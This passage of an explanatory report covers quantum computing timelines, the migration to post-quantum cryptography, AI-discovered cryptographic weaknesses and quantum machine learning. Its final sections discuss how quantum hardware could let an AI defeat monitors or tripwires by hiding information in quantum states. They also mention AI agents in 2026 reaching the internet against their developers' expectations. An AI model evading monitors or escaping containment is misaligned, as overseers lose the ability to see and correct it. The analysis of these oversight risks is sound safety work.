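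The superconducting rows of the table appear to show the opposite, with 4.5 million qubits for FeMoco and under half a million for the curve, but much of that difference comes from a choice to finish in hours. Kroell and colleagues calculate that the surface code needs 15 to 39 times as many qubits as their best design to reach the same speed. At that ratio, a 3.3-day FeMoco run would take roughly 110,000 to 290,000 qubits with the surface code. *Enabling Chemically Accurate Quantum Phase Estimation in the Early Fault-Tolerant Regime* (2026) estimates about 440,000 using another method.

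Breaking codes takes fewer operations than simulating FeMoco. Breaking a 256-bit curve takes 58 to 90 million Toffoli gates, while simulating FeMoco takes at least 340 million, and nearly 7 billion in Kroell and colleagues' design for the larger model. If engineers find it easier to add qubits than to make them reliable, the first machines may be large enough for either job but accurate enough only to break the curve.

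The value of a single run matters more than either count. One successful run of Shor's method gives an attacker a private key, while one FeMoco run gives a chemist a single energy, which Zhai and colleagues call only the starting point for understanding the reaction. Mapping a reaction might take a hundred energies, which would occupy the machine for 11 months at 3.3 days each. Ordinary computers can already supply many of those energies, but they cannot break the curve.

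The first important job that only a quantum computer can do may well be a harmful one, code breaking, even if a smaller machine is enough for some chemistry. Physicists will probably find quantum computers useful before then, for studying magnets and other simple models of materials. Researchers from Rutgers University, IBM and elsewhere have already controlled the behavior of up to 100 qubits on an IBM processor, although ordinary computers can often reproduce such experiments. One good algorithm, or one better method for ordinary computers, could change whether chemistry or code breaking comes first. It is much safer to expect uses with only a quadratic speedup to come after both. People can also remove much of the value of code breaking by changing their encryption in advance, without reducing the benefits to chemistry.

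Pappalardo and colleagues propose an intermediate test that would give some warning before quantum computers can break RSA-2048. The test is to solve a discrete logarithm problem with a 512-bit number, which takes 208 logical qubits and about 5 million Toffoli gates per run. They estimate that a machine using cat qubits would need 6,656 physical qubits and 21 minutes. Ordinary computers can already solve this problem, so the first quantum computer to solve it would create no new danger, but it would have run every part of the calculation that breaks RSA-2048. IBM's target for 2029 is 200 logical qubits, eight fewer than the test needs.

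## Replacing encryption before it can be broken

The US government published the first standard replacements for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography in 2024, and nobody is known to have built a quantum computer that could break the old methods. Supporters of differential technology development hope for this order, with the defense ready before the threat. But a new encryption method protects people only after they install it, and in 2026 AI began to find weaknesses in both the old methods and the new ones.

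### What public-key cryptography protects

Ordinary encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, and the recipient needs the same key to unscramble it. Your browser constantly connects to computers it shares no secret key with. Public-key cryptography lets the two sides agree on a key over a connection that anyone can listen to.

*Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) describes the basic method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In an example with very small numbers, everyone knows 5 and 23. Your browser picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The server picks 15, does the same and sends 19. Your browser then raises 19 to the sixth power, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 2. The server raises 8 to the fifteenth power, divides by 23 and also gets 2. Both sides now have the same key, 2, without having sent it.

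An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 8 and 19, and must find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. This is the discrete logarithm problem, which Shor's method solves. Trial and error works here only because the numbers are small. Modern browsers usually do the equivalent calculation with points on an elliptic curve.

Once the two sides share a key, they switch to a faster cipher, usually the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Shor's method doesn't work against AES, so the key exchange is the weak point.

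Public-key cryptography also makes digital signatures possible. The holder of a private key signs a document or a software update, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *The Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition* (LaMacchia, Campagna and Gropp, 2025) gives electronic passports as another use. If an attacker could forge a phone maker's signature, the phones would accept the attacker's software as a genuine update.

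### Why recorded traffic is already at risk

An attacker can record an encrypted conversation today, including the numbers the two sides exchanged, and keep it until a quantum computer can recover the key. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, said in December 2026 that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" for this purpose, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Better encryption installed later cannot protect conversations that attackers have already recorded.

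The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a test of whether an organization will replace its encryption in time. The organization passes if the number of years its data must stay secret, plus the number of years the migration will take, is no more than the number of years until somebody has a machine that can break the old encryption.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, replacing its encryption will take five, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption is eight years away. Records encrypted with the old method just before the replacement is finished would have to stay secret until year 15, seven years after that computer arrives.

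| When the hospital sends a record | Must stay secret until | Attacker can read it from | Years of secrecy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Year 10 | Year 8 | 2 |
| Year 2 | Year 12 | Year 8 | 4 |
| Year 5, just before the migration ends | Year 15 | Year 8 | 7 |

The hospital's new encryption is in use three years before the quantum computer arrives. Even so, an attacker can record everything the hospital sends before the migration ends and decrypt it once the machine exists, while the data is still sensitive.

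If the hospital finished its migration in one year, its greatest loss of secrecy would fall from seven years to three, but to pass Mosca's test it would have had to finish two years ago. A shop whose customer data must stay secret for only three years just passes with a five-year migration, since three plus five is eight.

Mosca's rule has two weaknesses. It depends on when a capable machine will arrive, which nobody knows. In June 2026, Vought told US federal agencies only that one may exist "in the coming decade" (*Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). The rule also treats all recorded data as readable from the day the machine starts working, but the first machines may be slow. A browser and server normally create a new key for every connection, so an attacker has to break the keys one at a time. At ten days per key, the running time of one proposed design, a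 machine could break about 36 a year. Its owner would use it on the communications of diplomats and weapons designers before ordinary people's purchases.

Organizations can wait longer to replace signatures than encryption, because a forged signature is useful only while somebody still relies on the key. They need to finish before a quantum computer can forge signatures, with no secrecy period to add. The exception is equipment whose verification key can't be changed. If a factory controller sold in 2029 has an old key fixed in its hardware and runs for 15 years, an attacker with a quantum computer could send it false updates until 2044. The NSA considers signatures on built-in software particularly hard to replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

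### What replaces the old methods

Most of the replacements rely on the problem of solving equations whose results contain small errors. Suppose a secret consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*, and its owner publishes the equations 2*x* + *y* = 8 and *x* + 3*y* = 9. Anyone can use school algebra to find that *x* is 3 and *y* is 2. But if the owner adds a small secret error to each result and publishes 9 and 8 instead, solving the equations gives 3.8 and 1.4, which round to the wrong numbers.

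With two unknowns, an attacker could find the secret by trying nearby values. A common version of the new key-exchange standard has 768 unknowns, and its numbers wrap around after 3,328 as the hours on a clock do after 12. To solve for that many unknowns, an attacker would have to combine hundreds of equations, which makes the errors grow until they hide the answer. Mathematicians call this lattice-based cryptography, because finding the secret amounts to finding the closest point in a regular grid, or lattice, with hundreds of dimensions. Nobody knows a fast way to do this at practical sizes on either an ordinary or a quantum computer.

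The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardized two lattice methods, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. A third standard, SLH-DSA, makes signatures from hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly. Vought describes SLH-DSA as a robust fallback that doesn't depend on lattices, but its signatures are much longer and slower to produce.

The new methods also send more data. A lattice key exchange takes 2,272 bytes, compared with 64 for one that uses an elliptic curve, according to Patton and Schwabe, who wrote for the internet company Cloudflare. A laptop can easily handle the extra data, but engineers have to rework software that expects small keys.

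Organizations can also use both kinds of method at once in a *hybrid* key exchange, where the two sides create one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then combine them into the final key. An attacker has to break both, so if somebody finds a flaw in ML-KEM, the elliptic curve still protects the conversation from anyone without a quantum computer. Vought warned agencies that hybrids add complexity and risks, and regards them as a stopgap.

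### How far the migration has got

The NSA announced in 2015 that the government needed to start replacing its public-key cryptography. LaMacchia and colleagues date the start of NIST's search for replacements to 2017. NIST published the first three standards on August 13, 2024, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post Quantum Cryptography*, about nine years after the NSA's announcement.

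In March 2026, Google set a 2029 target for finishing its own migration to post-quantum cryptography. Computer Weekly's *Google targets 2029 for post-quantum cyber readiness* reports that the company cited progress in quantum hardware and error correction, as well as lower estimates of the resources needed for factoring. Google also raised the priority of digital signatures.

The US government set its deadlines in June 2026 with Executive Order 14412 and the Office of Management and Budget's memo to agencies, M-26-15. The early dates apply to the most valuable and sensitive federal systems. In October, NIST published a schedule for retiring the old encryption methods, described in Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*. Military and intelligence networks follow separate rules, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto,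 2026) gives the first date for those.

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods |
| 2029 | Google's target for its own migration |
| End of 2030 | Priority federal systems switch their key exchange |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates the old methods, so that users must judge and accept the risk |
| End of 2031 | Priority federal systems switch their signatures |
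| 2035 | Other federal systems finish, and NIST then disallows the old methods |

The government gave key exchange the earlier date, which makes sense if attackers are recording traffic, but the deadlines still leave long-lived secrets at risk. If a quantum computer capable of breaking current encryption arrived at the end of 2035, anything a priority system sent in late 2030 would have been protected for only five years. Vought told agencies to consider giving priority to data they expect to remain sensitive in 2030, which applies part of Mosca's reasoning but doesn't account for data that must stay secret much longer.

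Web traffic has moved to post-quantum encryption fastest. Patton and Schwabe reported in 2025 that over 35% of the human web traffic Cloudflare handled already used post-quantum key exchange, and the share has probably grown since. A few companies make most browsers and run many of the servers, so they can switch millions of people with an automatic update. But the 35% covers only key exchange, and Cloudflare was then just beginning its main push on signatures.

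Elsewhere, the work is slow. One reason is that many applications and devices come with their own cryptography and have to be updated separately, according to the security company QuSecure, quoted by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. NIST found that earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years. Counting from 2024, that pace would put the end of this migration between 2034 and 2044, so to meet the 2035 cutoff it would have to be about as fast as the fastest of those. LaMacchia and colleagues add that the earlier changes were simpler.

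The federal government estimated in 2024 that upgrading its civilian systems would cost $7.1 billion. LaMacchia and colleagues also worried that enthusiasm for generative AI would distract private companies from paying for their own migration. If they are right, AI was already delaying the switch to new encryption when it began to speed up attacks.

### Claude's attack on HAWK

NIST is still looking for more signature methods because the existing ones are bulky. One candidate was HAWK, a compact lattice-based scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In late July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to attack it.

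Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the project took about 60 hours of work and $100,000 in computing. The person supervising Claude had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in lattices, and mostly gave advice on how to organize the work. The attack roughly halved HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a private key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

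Larger versions of HAWK remained impractical to attack. Its designers could have restored the lost strength by doubling the size of the keys, but HAWK's main selling point was efficiency. According to an Ars Technica article that fast-feed reposted, the developer withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement. Nobody had deployed it, so no website or product had to change.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, on the blog Cryptography Engineering, found it especially concerning that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics. Claude had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone before. Green thinks this was possible because too few people have ever studied these problems closely, for RSA as well as for lattices. If so, there may be many other weaknesses that AI systems could find through patient searching.

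People have broken candidates too. In 2022, NIST had just advanced an encryption method called SIKE to its fourth round when researchers broke it completely, with an attack that ran in about an hour on a laptop. The review is meant to find such flaws. But two years of expert scrutiny missed a weakness in HAWK that Claude found in 60 hours, which suggests that scrutiny by people alone is weaker evidence of security than it seemed.

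Anthropic announced a second result at the same time, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. It has no practical use, because an attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Claude found the main idea within days, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it, but most results can't be checked that way, so people who can check AI's claims may become the scarce resource in cryptography.

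### The November lattice papers

HAWK was only a candidate, but governments and companies are now moving to the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, written with unreleased Claude models. One contains a new quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind both standards.

The algorithm is faster than earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. As a made-up example of how this can happen, suppose the old method takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size *n*, and the new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)³. The new method is then much faster at a size of 4,096, where it takes 2¹⁷²⁸ steps instead of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, but much slower at a size of 256, where it takes 2⁵¹² steps instead of 2²⁵⁶.

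Anthropic tried to turn the algorithm into a practical threat and couldn't. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of 21 outside cryptographers, agreed that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. Researchers told NPR for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack would need a machine with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

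The result is still relevant to the standards because ML-KEM and ML-DSA use *structured* lattices, which means they build their large tables of numbers from smaller repeating patterns. This makes keys shorter and calculations faster. Anthropic said the new algorithm lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones, which have no such patterns. Anthropic had looked for better attacks on unstructured lattices and found none, which the reviewers also counted as evidence in favor of these lattices.

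Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth". Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin worried that it points to a vulnerability that later discoveries could exploit, given how quickly AI is advancing in mathematics. These views are compatible, because Vaikuntanathan was assessing the current algorithm while Aaronson was concerned about future ones.

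Neither view is a reason to postpone the migration. Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at the University of California San Diego, pointed out that organizations that stop migrating will remain on older methods such as RSA, which a far smaller quantum computer could break (Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*). The review group advised organizations to choose the strongest settings they can support, use hybrids, and design systems so that engineers can quickly swap one method for another, a property known as *crypto-agility*.

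The group also urged NIST to standardize more methods based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. Relying on one family of problems is risky when AI can search it for flaws at $100,000 per attempt.

### The weaknesses that nobody has published

Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA told the operators of national security systems to accelerate their migration immediately. The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat.

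On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic explained that the agencies meant other findings, not the lattice papers that many people had assumed. Each company had been testing unreleased models and had independently discovered that certain cryptographic methods used online are weaker than people thought. The flaws lie in the mathematics of those methods, so correcting a program can't fix them. According to the companies, the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

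OpenAI and Anthropic said they would not publish their methods or exact timelines. The public doesn't know which systems are weaker than people thought, or by how much. It also doesn't know what an attack would cost, when the companies made their discoveries, or whether anyone else has made them.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. This suggests an attack that runs on ordinary computers, since nobody can buy a large quantum computer. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

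The NSA also told operators to remove several methods that the government has not approved. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that some of these are common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies, and that the NSA did not say anyone had broken them. The NSA suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. None of this proves where the weaknesses are, because a quantum computer would break P-256 anyway and both companies already had reason to replace it.

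The strongest evidence that the findings are serious is that the two companies have sped up the migration of their own systems. They had planned to migrate several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner. That is about three and a half years before the US government's deadline for its own most sensitive systems, and at least eight years before its deadline for the rest.

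Mosca's rule applies to any way of breaking encryption, and an attack that needs no quantum computer could come much sooner. If the hospital's encryption is broken in three years instead of eight, a record it sends today loses seven years of secrecy instead of two. Anything it sends between year three and the end of its migration in year five has no secrecy, and attackers could also forge its signatures during those two years.

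### Early warning or help to attackers

The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that in the weeks before its public warning, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, says that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this. VandeHei adds that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. The companies seem to be continuing at least some tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

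Shafi Goldwasser (2026), who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* against slowing discovery, though she supports caution about disclosing discoveries. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so a pause would remove the source of that trust. No one can assume, either, that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. OpenAI and Anthropic, which quoted the argument in their joint statement, also benefit from being left to continue, but the argument doesn't depend on any of their motives.

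Some of the evidence supports Goldwasser. Two rival companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, and VandeHei reports that Google has made similar but lesser progress. If three American companies can do this, a Chinese one probably can before long. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, while replacing cryptography takes a decade or more.

The worry about theft is also reasonable. Whether the research helps depends on how likely theft is and on what defenders do with the warning. If the warning leads the hospital to migrate in three years instead of five, the greatest loss of secrecy falls from seven years to five. But if someone steals the research and this brings the attack forward from year eight to year four, the greatest loss is nine years. With a 20% chance of theft, the average is 5.8 years, which is less than the seven years lost without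 the warning, so the research is worth the risk. With these numbers, it stays worthwhile until the chance of theft reaches 50%.

If the hospital ignores the warning and still takes five years, the greatest loss is seven years without theft and ten with it, for an average of 7.6. In that case, the research has made things worse. These numbers are invented, but early warning helps only people who act on it, which is a strong argument for setting firm migration deadlines and helping organizations that can't afford to meet them.

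The argument for a pause is also stronger for research on breaking old encryption methods than for research on testing their replacements. Once defenders know that an old method is weak and have decided to replace it, a better attack on it tells them little more than which systems to fix first, but it would be very useful to a thief. Any flaw that AI can find in ML-KEM, a replacement, would do much less harm if found now than after 2035, when most of the world may depend on it and would have to migrate again. Green thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at this work, because the world is already changing its encryption. The New York Times described a pause on all cryptography research, which would stop the useful work along with the dangerous work.

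Secrecy also causes problems. Anthropic shared the lattice results with outside cryptographers in November and published them weeks later. In the meantime, rumors spread that AI had broken RSA, and cryptocurrency markets fell into turmoil. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz called the delay shameful because the results turned out to be harmless. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, puts more of the blame on the people who speculated instead of waiting. Some delay was unavoidable because someone had to check that the results were harmless before Anthropic could safely publish them, and a few weeks seems acceptable.

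The review group asked AI companies to publish more about their failed attacks, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. This would help NIST and everyone else decide which of the new methods to trust, while giving attackers very little they could use.

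## Whether quantum computing would speed up AI or make it safer

AI has already helped people design smaller quantum circuits and find weaknesses in encryption. But nobody has yet shown that a quantum computer can train a useful AI model faster than ordinary chips, and researchers understand several of the reasons.

### Why machine learning is a poor fit

Much of the early hope that quantum computers would speed up AI came from a 2009 method by Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd for solving linear equations, which appear throughout machine learning. The number of steps in the main calculation grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, which is only about 30 for a billion unknowns. But Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) conclude in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* that nobody knows of a specific problem on which such methods give an exponential speedup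 from start to finish. All three work for Google, which builds quantum computers, so they have no obvious reason to be pessimistic.

One obstacle is loading the data. Before the calculation starts, the computer has to encode a billion ordinary numbers as amplitudes, which takes about a billion operations. Quantum random access memory (QRAM), which a quantum computer could read at many addresses at once, would let it reuse the data without reloading them, but nobody has built QRAM at a useful scale.

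Reading the answer is also hard. Thirty qubits can hold a billion answers as amplitudes, but measuring them yields only 30 bits. To recover a billion answers, even at one bit each, you would have to run the calculation at least 33 million times. The method therefore suits problems that need only a summary of the solution, such as an average.

One of the field's best examples of a quantum speedup was a method for recommending products, which predicts what customers will like from a table of past ratings. It seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary method, but it assumed that the data was already stored in a structure that made loading quick. In 2018 Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, showed that an ordinary computer could use the same structure to draw a random sample that favored the largest entries, and that a modest sample was enough for a good recommendation. This removed the apparent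 exponential advantage, and researchers have since found ordinary methods that catch up with several other quantum ones.

Another approach is to build quantum neural networks, which are circuits with adjustable settings. An ordinary computer changes each setting slightly, checks whether the circuit's errors fall, and keeps the changes that help. In many large circuits, almost no small change has a noticeable effect, a problem called a *barren plateau*. If each added qubit doubled the number of runs needed to detect an improvement, a 50-qubit circuit would need about 10¹⁵ runs to choose a single change, which would take about 36 years at a million runs a second.

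Some circuits avoid barren plateaus, but Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, found that an ordinary computer could do the work in every standard case they examined, sometimes after a quantum computer had collected some data at the start. Plateaus appear because the space of possible quantum states grows exponentially with the number of qubits, so a small change to a circuit's settings has almost no measurable effect. The known ways to avoid them confine the calculation to a small part of that space, where an ordinary computer can usually follow it. The team didn't prove that this always happens, and they constructed one highly contrived exception. They also think that well-chosen starting settings might help.

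### Why the largest speedups need structure

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, November 2026) settled a question from 2008 about where large quantum speedups can come from. Non-public Anthropic models found the proof, and the proof-checking program Lean verified it.

A quantum computer can read many positions of its input at once. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question after T such reads. Turturean proved that if its chance of answering yes varies much from input to input, at least one input bit has a sizable influence on that chance. An ordinary program can read that bit, then the most influential of those that remain, and continue until the rest hardly matter. On most random inputs, it can estimate the quantum computer's answer using a number of reads that grows as a fixed power of T rather than exponentially.

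Shor's method is not bound by this limit because its inputs repeat at regular intervals, which almost no random input does. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that the limit doesn't extend to search problems, where the computer has to produce a solution instead of a yes or no. Swayne (2026) explains in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the limit concerns how often a computer reads its data, not how long it takes to process them.

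The theorem leaves plenty of room for practical gains. Turturean's formula allows the ordinary program up to (4T)⁸/(ε¹⁴δ⁸) reads, where T is the number of quantum reads, ε is the permitted error and δ is the share of inputs on which the program may fail. For ten quantum reads, with ε and δ both set at 0.1, that is about 7 × 10³⁴ reads. Photographs and sentences also differ from random inputs because they have a great deal of structure, but nobody knows whether quantum computers can use it.

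### The strongest results of 2025 and 2026

Quantum computers have their clearest advantage in learning from *quantum data*, meaning unmeasured quantum states from a sensor, a material or another quantum computer. Measuring each state as it arrives destroys some of its information. A quantum computer can instead store several states and process them together, which for certain tasks lets it learn from exponentially fewer states. Ordinary computers can't make up the difference with more processing, because the missing information was never recorded.

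Noise can erase this advantage. *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (2026) studied one such task under realistic errors and found that the advantage can survive with tens of qubits, but that errors in the measuring circuit eliminate it beyond a certain size. Engineers also need better ways to move a quantum state from a sensor into a computer intact. The advantage doesn't help companies that train their models on text and images.

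For ordinary data, Tomašev and colleagues highlight a 2025 result by Hsin-Yuan Huang and others on generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling their training data. Huang's team found a class of these models that a quantum computer can train efficiently but whose output an ordinary computer can't reproduce. It's still unclear whether any real dataset resembles what these models produce.

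*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is closer to practical use, but it saves memory, not time. The method uses each data point once and then discards it. Suppose each data point gives one of N items and its yes or no label. Whenever an item labeled yes arrives, the quantum computer turns that item's phase by a tiny angle. After every item has come up many times, the turns add up to half a circle for each item labeled yes and zero for each item labeled no. The computer can then look up all the labels at once, without QRAM.

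For N items, one lookup with error ε uses about N/ε data points, and a calculation with Q lookups uses about NQ²/ε. With a million items, 100 lookups and an error of 0.1, that comes to 10¹¹ data points, or about 100,000 per item.

Zhao and colleagues proved that for some tasks, an ordinary computer that sees the same number of data points needs exponentially more memory than a quantum computer, however long it runs. They simulated their quantum method on film reviews and on gene activity in single cells. It needed fewer than 60 logical qubits, while ordinary methods had to store 10,000 to a million times as many numbers. Even the upper end is about 60 million numbers, which fit easily on a phone. They acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory takes a comparable number of steps and may be faster in practice. The advantage would matter for data too large to keep, such as the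 output of a particle collider. The simulated tasks were simple, like sorting reviews into positive and negative, and far from training a language model.

### The optimists' case

Maria Spiropulu, a physicist at Caltech, and Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory and co-authored the memory result, expect much more. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), they predict that the two technologies will have merged by around 2050, when by their reckoning AI will be a hundred years old.

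Their best argument is that quantum computers can produce training data that AI can't get any other way. In a fusion reactor, for example, the fuel reaches temperatures and pressures like those at Jupiter's core, and experiments that recreate them last only billionths of a second. Quantum computers could simulate these conditions, and an ordinary AI model could learn from the results. Google and Berkeley researchers have shown that the behavior of atomic nuclei, which a quantum computer can simulate, reveals details of the shapes of small organic molecules. Researchers hope to eventually do the same for proteins.

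Tomašev and colleagues also suspect that quantum computing's first contribution to AI with real-world effects will be training data. This data would mainly improve AI for chemistry, materials and physics, and it has to compete with simulations on ordinary computers, which can now handle the FeMoco model.

Spiropulu and Neven make a far more ambitious and more speculative claim about neural networks. They estimate that training a network on n examples for t rounds takes an ordinary computer about t × n² units of work, because the network usually has about as many adjustable numbers as there are examples. A proposed quantum method would need only about n + t × log n units for certain kinds of network. With a trillion examples and 100 rounds, the work would fall from 10²⁶ units to about 10¹². An improvement that large would transform AI even if each quantum step were a million times slower than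 an ordinary one.

But the method needs a large QRAM, which Spiropulu and Neven themselves call "aspirational". Nobody knows how to make such a memory reliable at a reasonable cost. Loading a trillion examples one at a time, at ten microseconds each, would take about four months, and the memory would then have to preserve them all in a quantum state during training.

Spiropulu and Neven also think it is plausible that an AI with a quantum computer would beat one without at chess or Go, since choosing a move is an optimization problem. This is a guess, and according to their table of algorithms, speedups beyond quadratic exist only for very specific optimization problems.

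Spiropulu and Neven's most speculative ideas are about the mind. Neven and others have proposed that a moment of consciousness arises whenever a quantum system enters a superposition, a combination of several states at once. If so, only a quantum AI could have experiences or free will. As early support, Spiropulu and Neven mention unpublished data suggesting that different isotopes of xenon, an anesthetic gas, differ in strength. Confirming this would give physicists something to explain about anesthesia, but it would fall far short of showing that superpositions create experience. The rest of their case doesn't depend on this proposal.

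### Why more speed would not solve alignment

If quantum computers did speed up AI, alignment researchers might benefit too. Sevilla and Moreno (2019) concluded in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* that quantum computing was unlikely to help with the problems then holding alignment back, though they called this conclusion exploratory.

They reduced quantum computing to three rules. The first, *quantum speedup*, is that a quantum computer is at most exponentially faster than a classical one, and usually only quadratically faster. The second, *quantum obfuscation*, is that nobody can efficiently read a quantum computer's state while it runs, because reading destroys the state and no one can copy it first. The third, *quantum isolation*, is that a quantum computer can't affect the outside world without part of its state becoming classical.

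An ordinary computer could do anything a quantum computer does if it had enough time. Sevilla and Moreno therefore treat quantum computers as accelerators, which add computing power without adding a new kind of AI. Accelerators help with precisely stated problems, such as factoring. Alignment researchers have no agreed mathematical statement of their goal, and faster hardware won't provide one. Quantum computers could help later, once researchers have safe methods and need to make them efficient enough to compete.

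Sevilla and Moreno then divide alignment work into *incentive design*, which means building an AI so that it pursues good goals, and *active oversight*, which means watching an AI and stepping in when something goes wrong. Hardware should make no difference to incentive design, because a design that is safe only while the AI lacks computing power isn't really safe. Oversight can depend on hardware, and all four of their exceptions concern it:

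- A *tripwire* raises an alarm when an AI tries to tamper with its own reward. If the alarm works by inspecting the AI's internal state, a quantum state could defeat it. An ordinary AI that encrypts its notes for no reason looks suspicious, but an AI that keeps information in a superposition may just be using the hardware normally. Sevilla and Moreno suggest building the alarm into the quantum computer, as a qubit that flips if any branch of the calculation misbehaves.
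- *Adversarial blinding* hides from an AI how its overseers calculate its reward. They could base the reward on patterns that only a quantum computer can generate efficiently, provided that the AI has no access to one.
- In *informed oversight*, an overseer with a quantum computer could check things that an AI without one would need exponential time to work out.
- Overseers might hope to detect *side effects*, or unexpected contact with the outside world, because contact disturbs a quantum state. But checking for the disturbance causes one too. An AI that doesn't mind losing part of its quantum state can also act on the world freely, so a quantum computer is no natural cage.

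### What has changed since 2019

The speedup rule has held up well for computing, and Turturean's theorem supports it. The rule doesn't cover learning from quantum data, where even unlimited computing time can't replace the lost information. Learning from quantum data gives AI a new way to study the physical world, but it doesn't help anyone define alignment.

Sevilla and Moreno also sharply distinguished computing power from insight, but AI has made that distinction less clear. When copies of Claude can run alignment experiments, a developer can turn computing power into research results, at least for questions where results can be clearly scored. Any cheaper source of computing would therefore help alignment more than it would have in 2019. Quantum computers would help in this way only if they could run AI models faster, and so far there is no sign that they can.

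Oversight has become much more important since Sevilla and Moreno wrote. They gave their exceptions little weight because most alignment proposals then concerned incentive design, but developers now rely heavily on reading models' written reasoning and internal activity. Today's models run on ordinary chips, where a developer can copy every internal number, even if nobody fully understands what the numbers mean. If a developer moved part of a model onto a quantum computer, monitors could no longer read that part as it ran.

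Two of the exceptions assume that overseers have quantum computers and the AI doesn't, which may be hard to guarantee. Techno-Science's *A calculation that would take a century completed in just 19 seconds* describes an experiment on an IBM processor that people can use over the internet, and in 2026 several AI agents got onto the internet when their developers thought they couldn't. Existing quantum processors would be of little use to such an agent, but a reliable one available online might help it.

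Researchers are also learning to check quantum calculations that no ordinary computer can repeat. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* describes a July 2026 paper in which researchers validated the process instead of comparing the result with a known answer. This can show that a machine ran a program correctly, but not that the program is harmless. Formal verification can prove that ordinary software meets a stated requirement, and *Provably safe systems* (2023) lists extending it to quantum computers as work that safety researchers still have to do.

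### Which arguments from the 2020 canvassing held up

Many of the experts who wrote to Pew Research Center in 2020 already recognized the main difficulties. The hopeful ones mostly argued that more computing power would leave room for ethical checks. One anonymous respondent expected cheaper computing to let developers include considerations they would otherwise leave out.

Safety checks use computing power, as in Anthropic's review of 9.2 million suspicious transcripts. But Anthropic did that review with ordinary chips, and extra computing power helps safety only if developers use it for safety work. Quantum computers wouldn't have fixed OpenAI's reported failure to give its alignment team the computing power it had promised.

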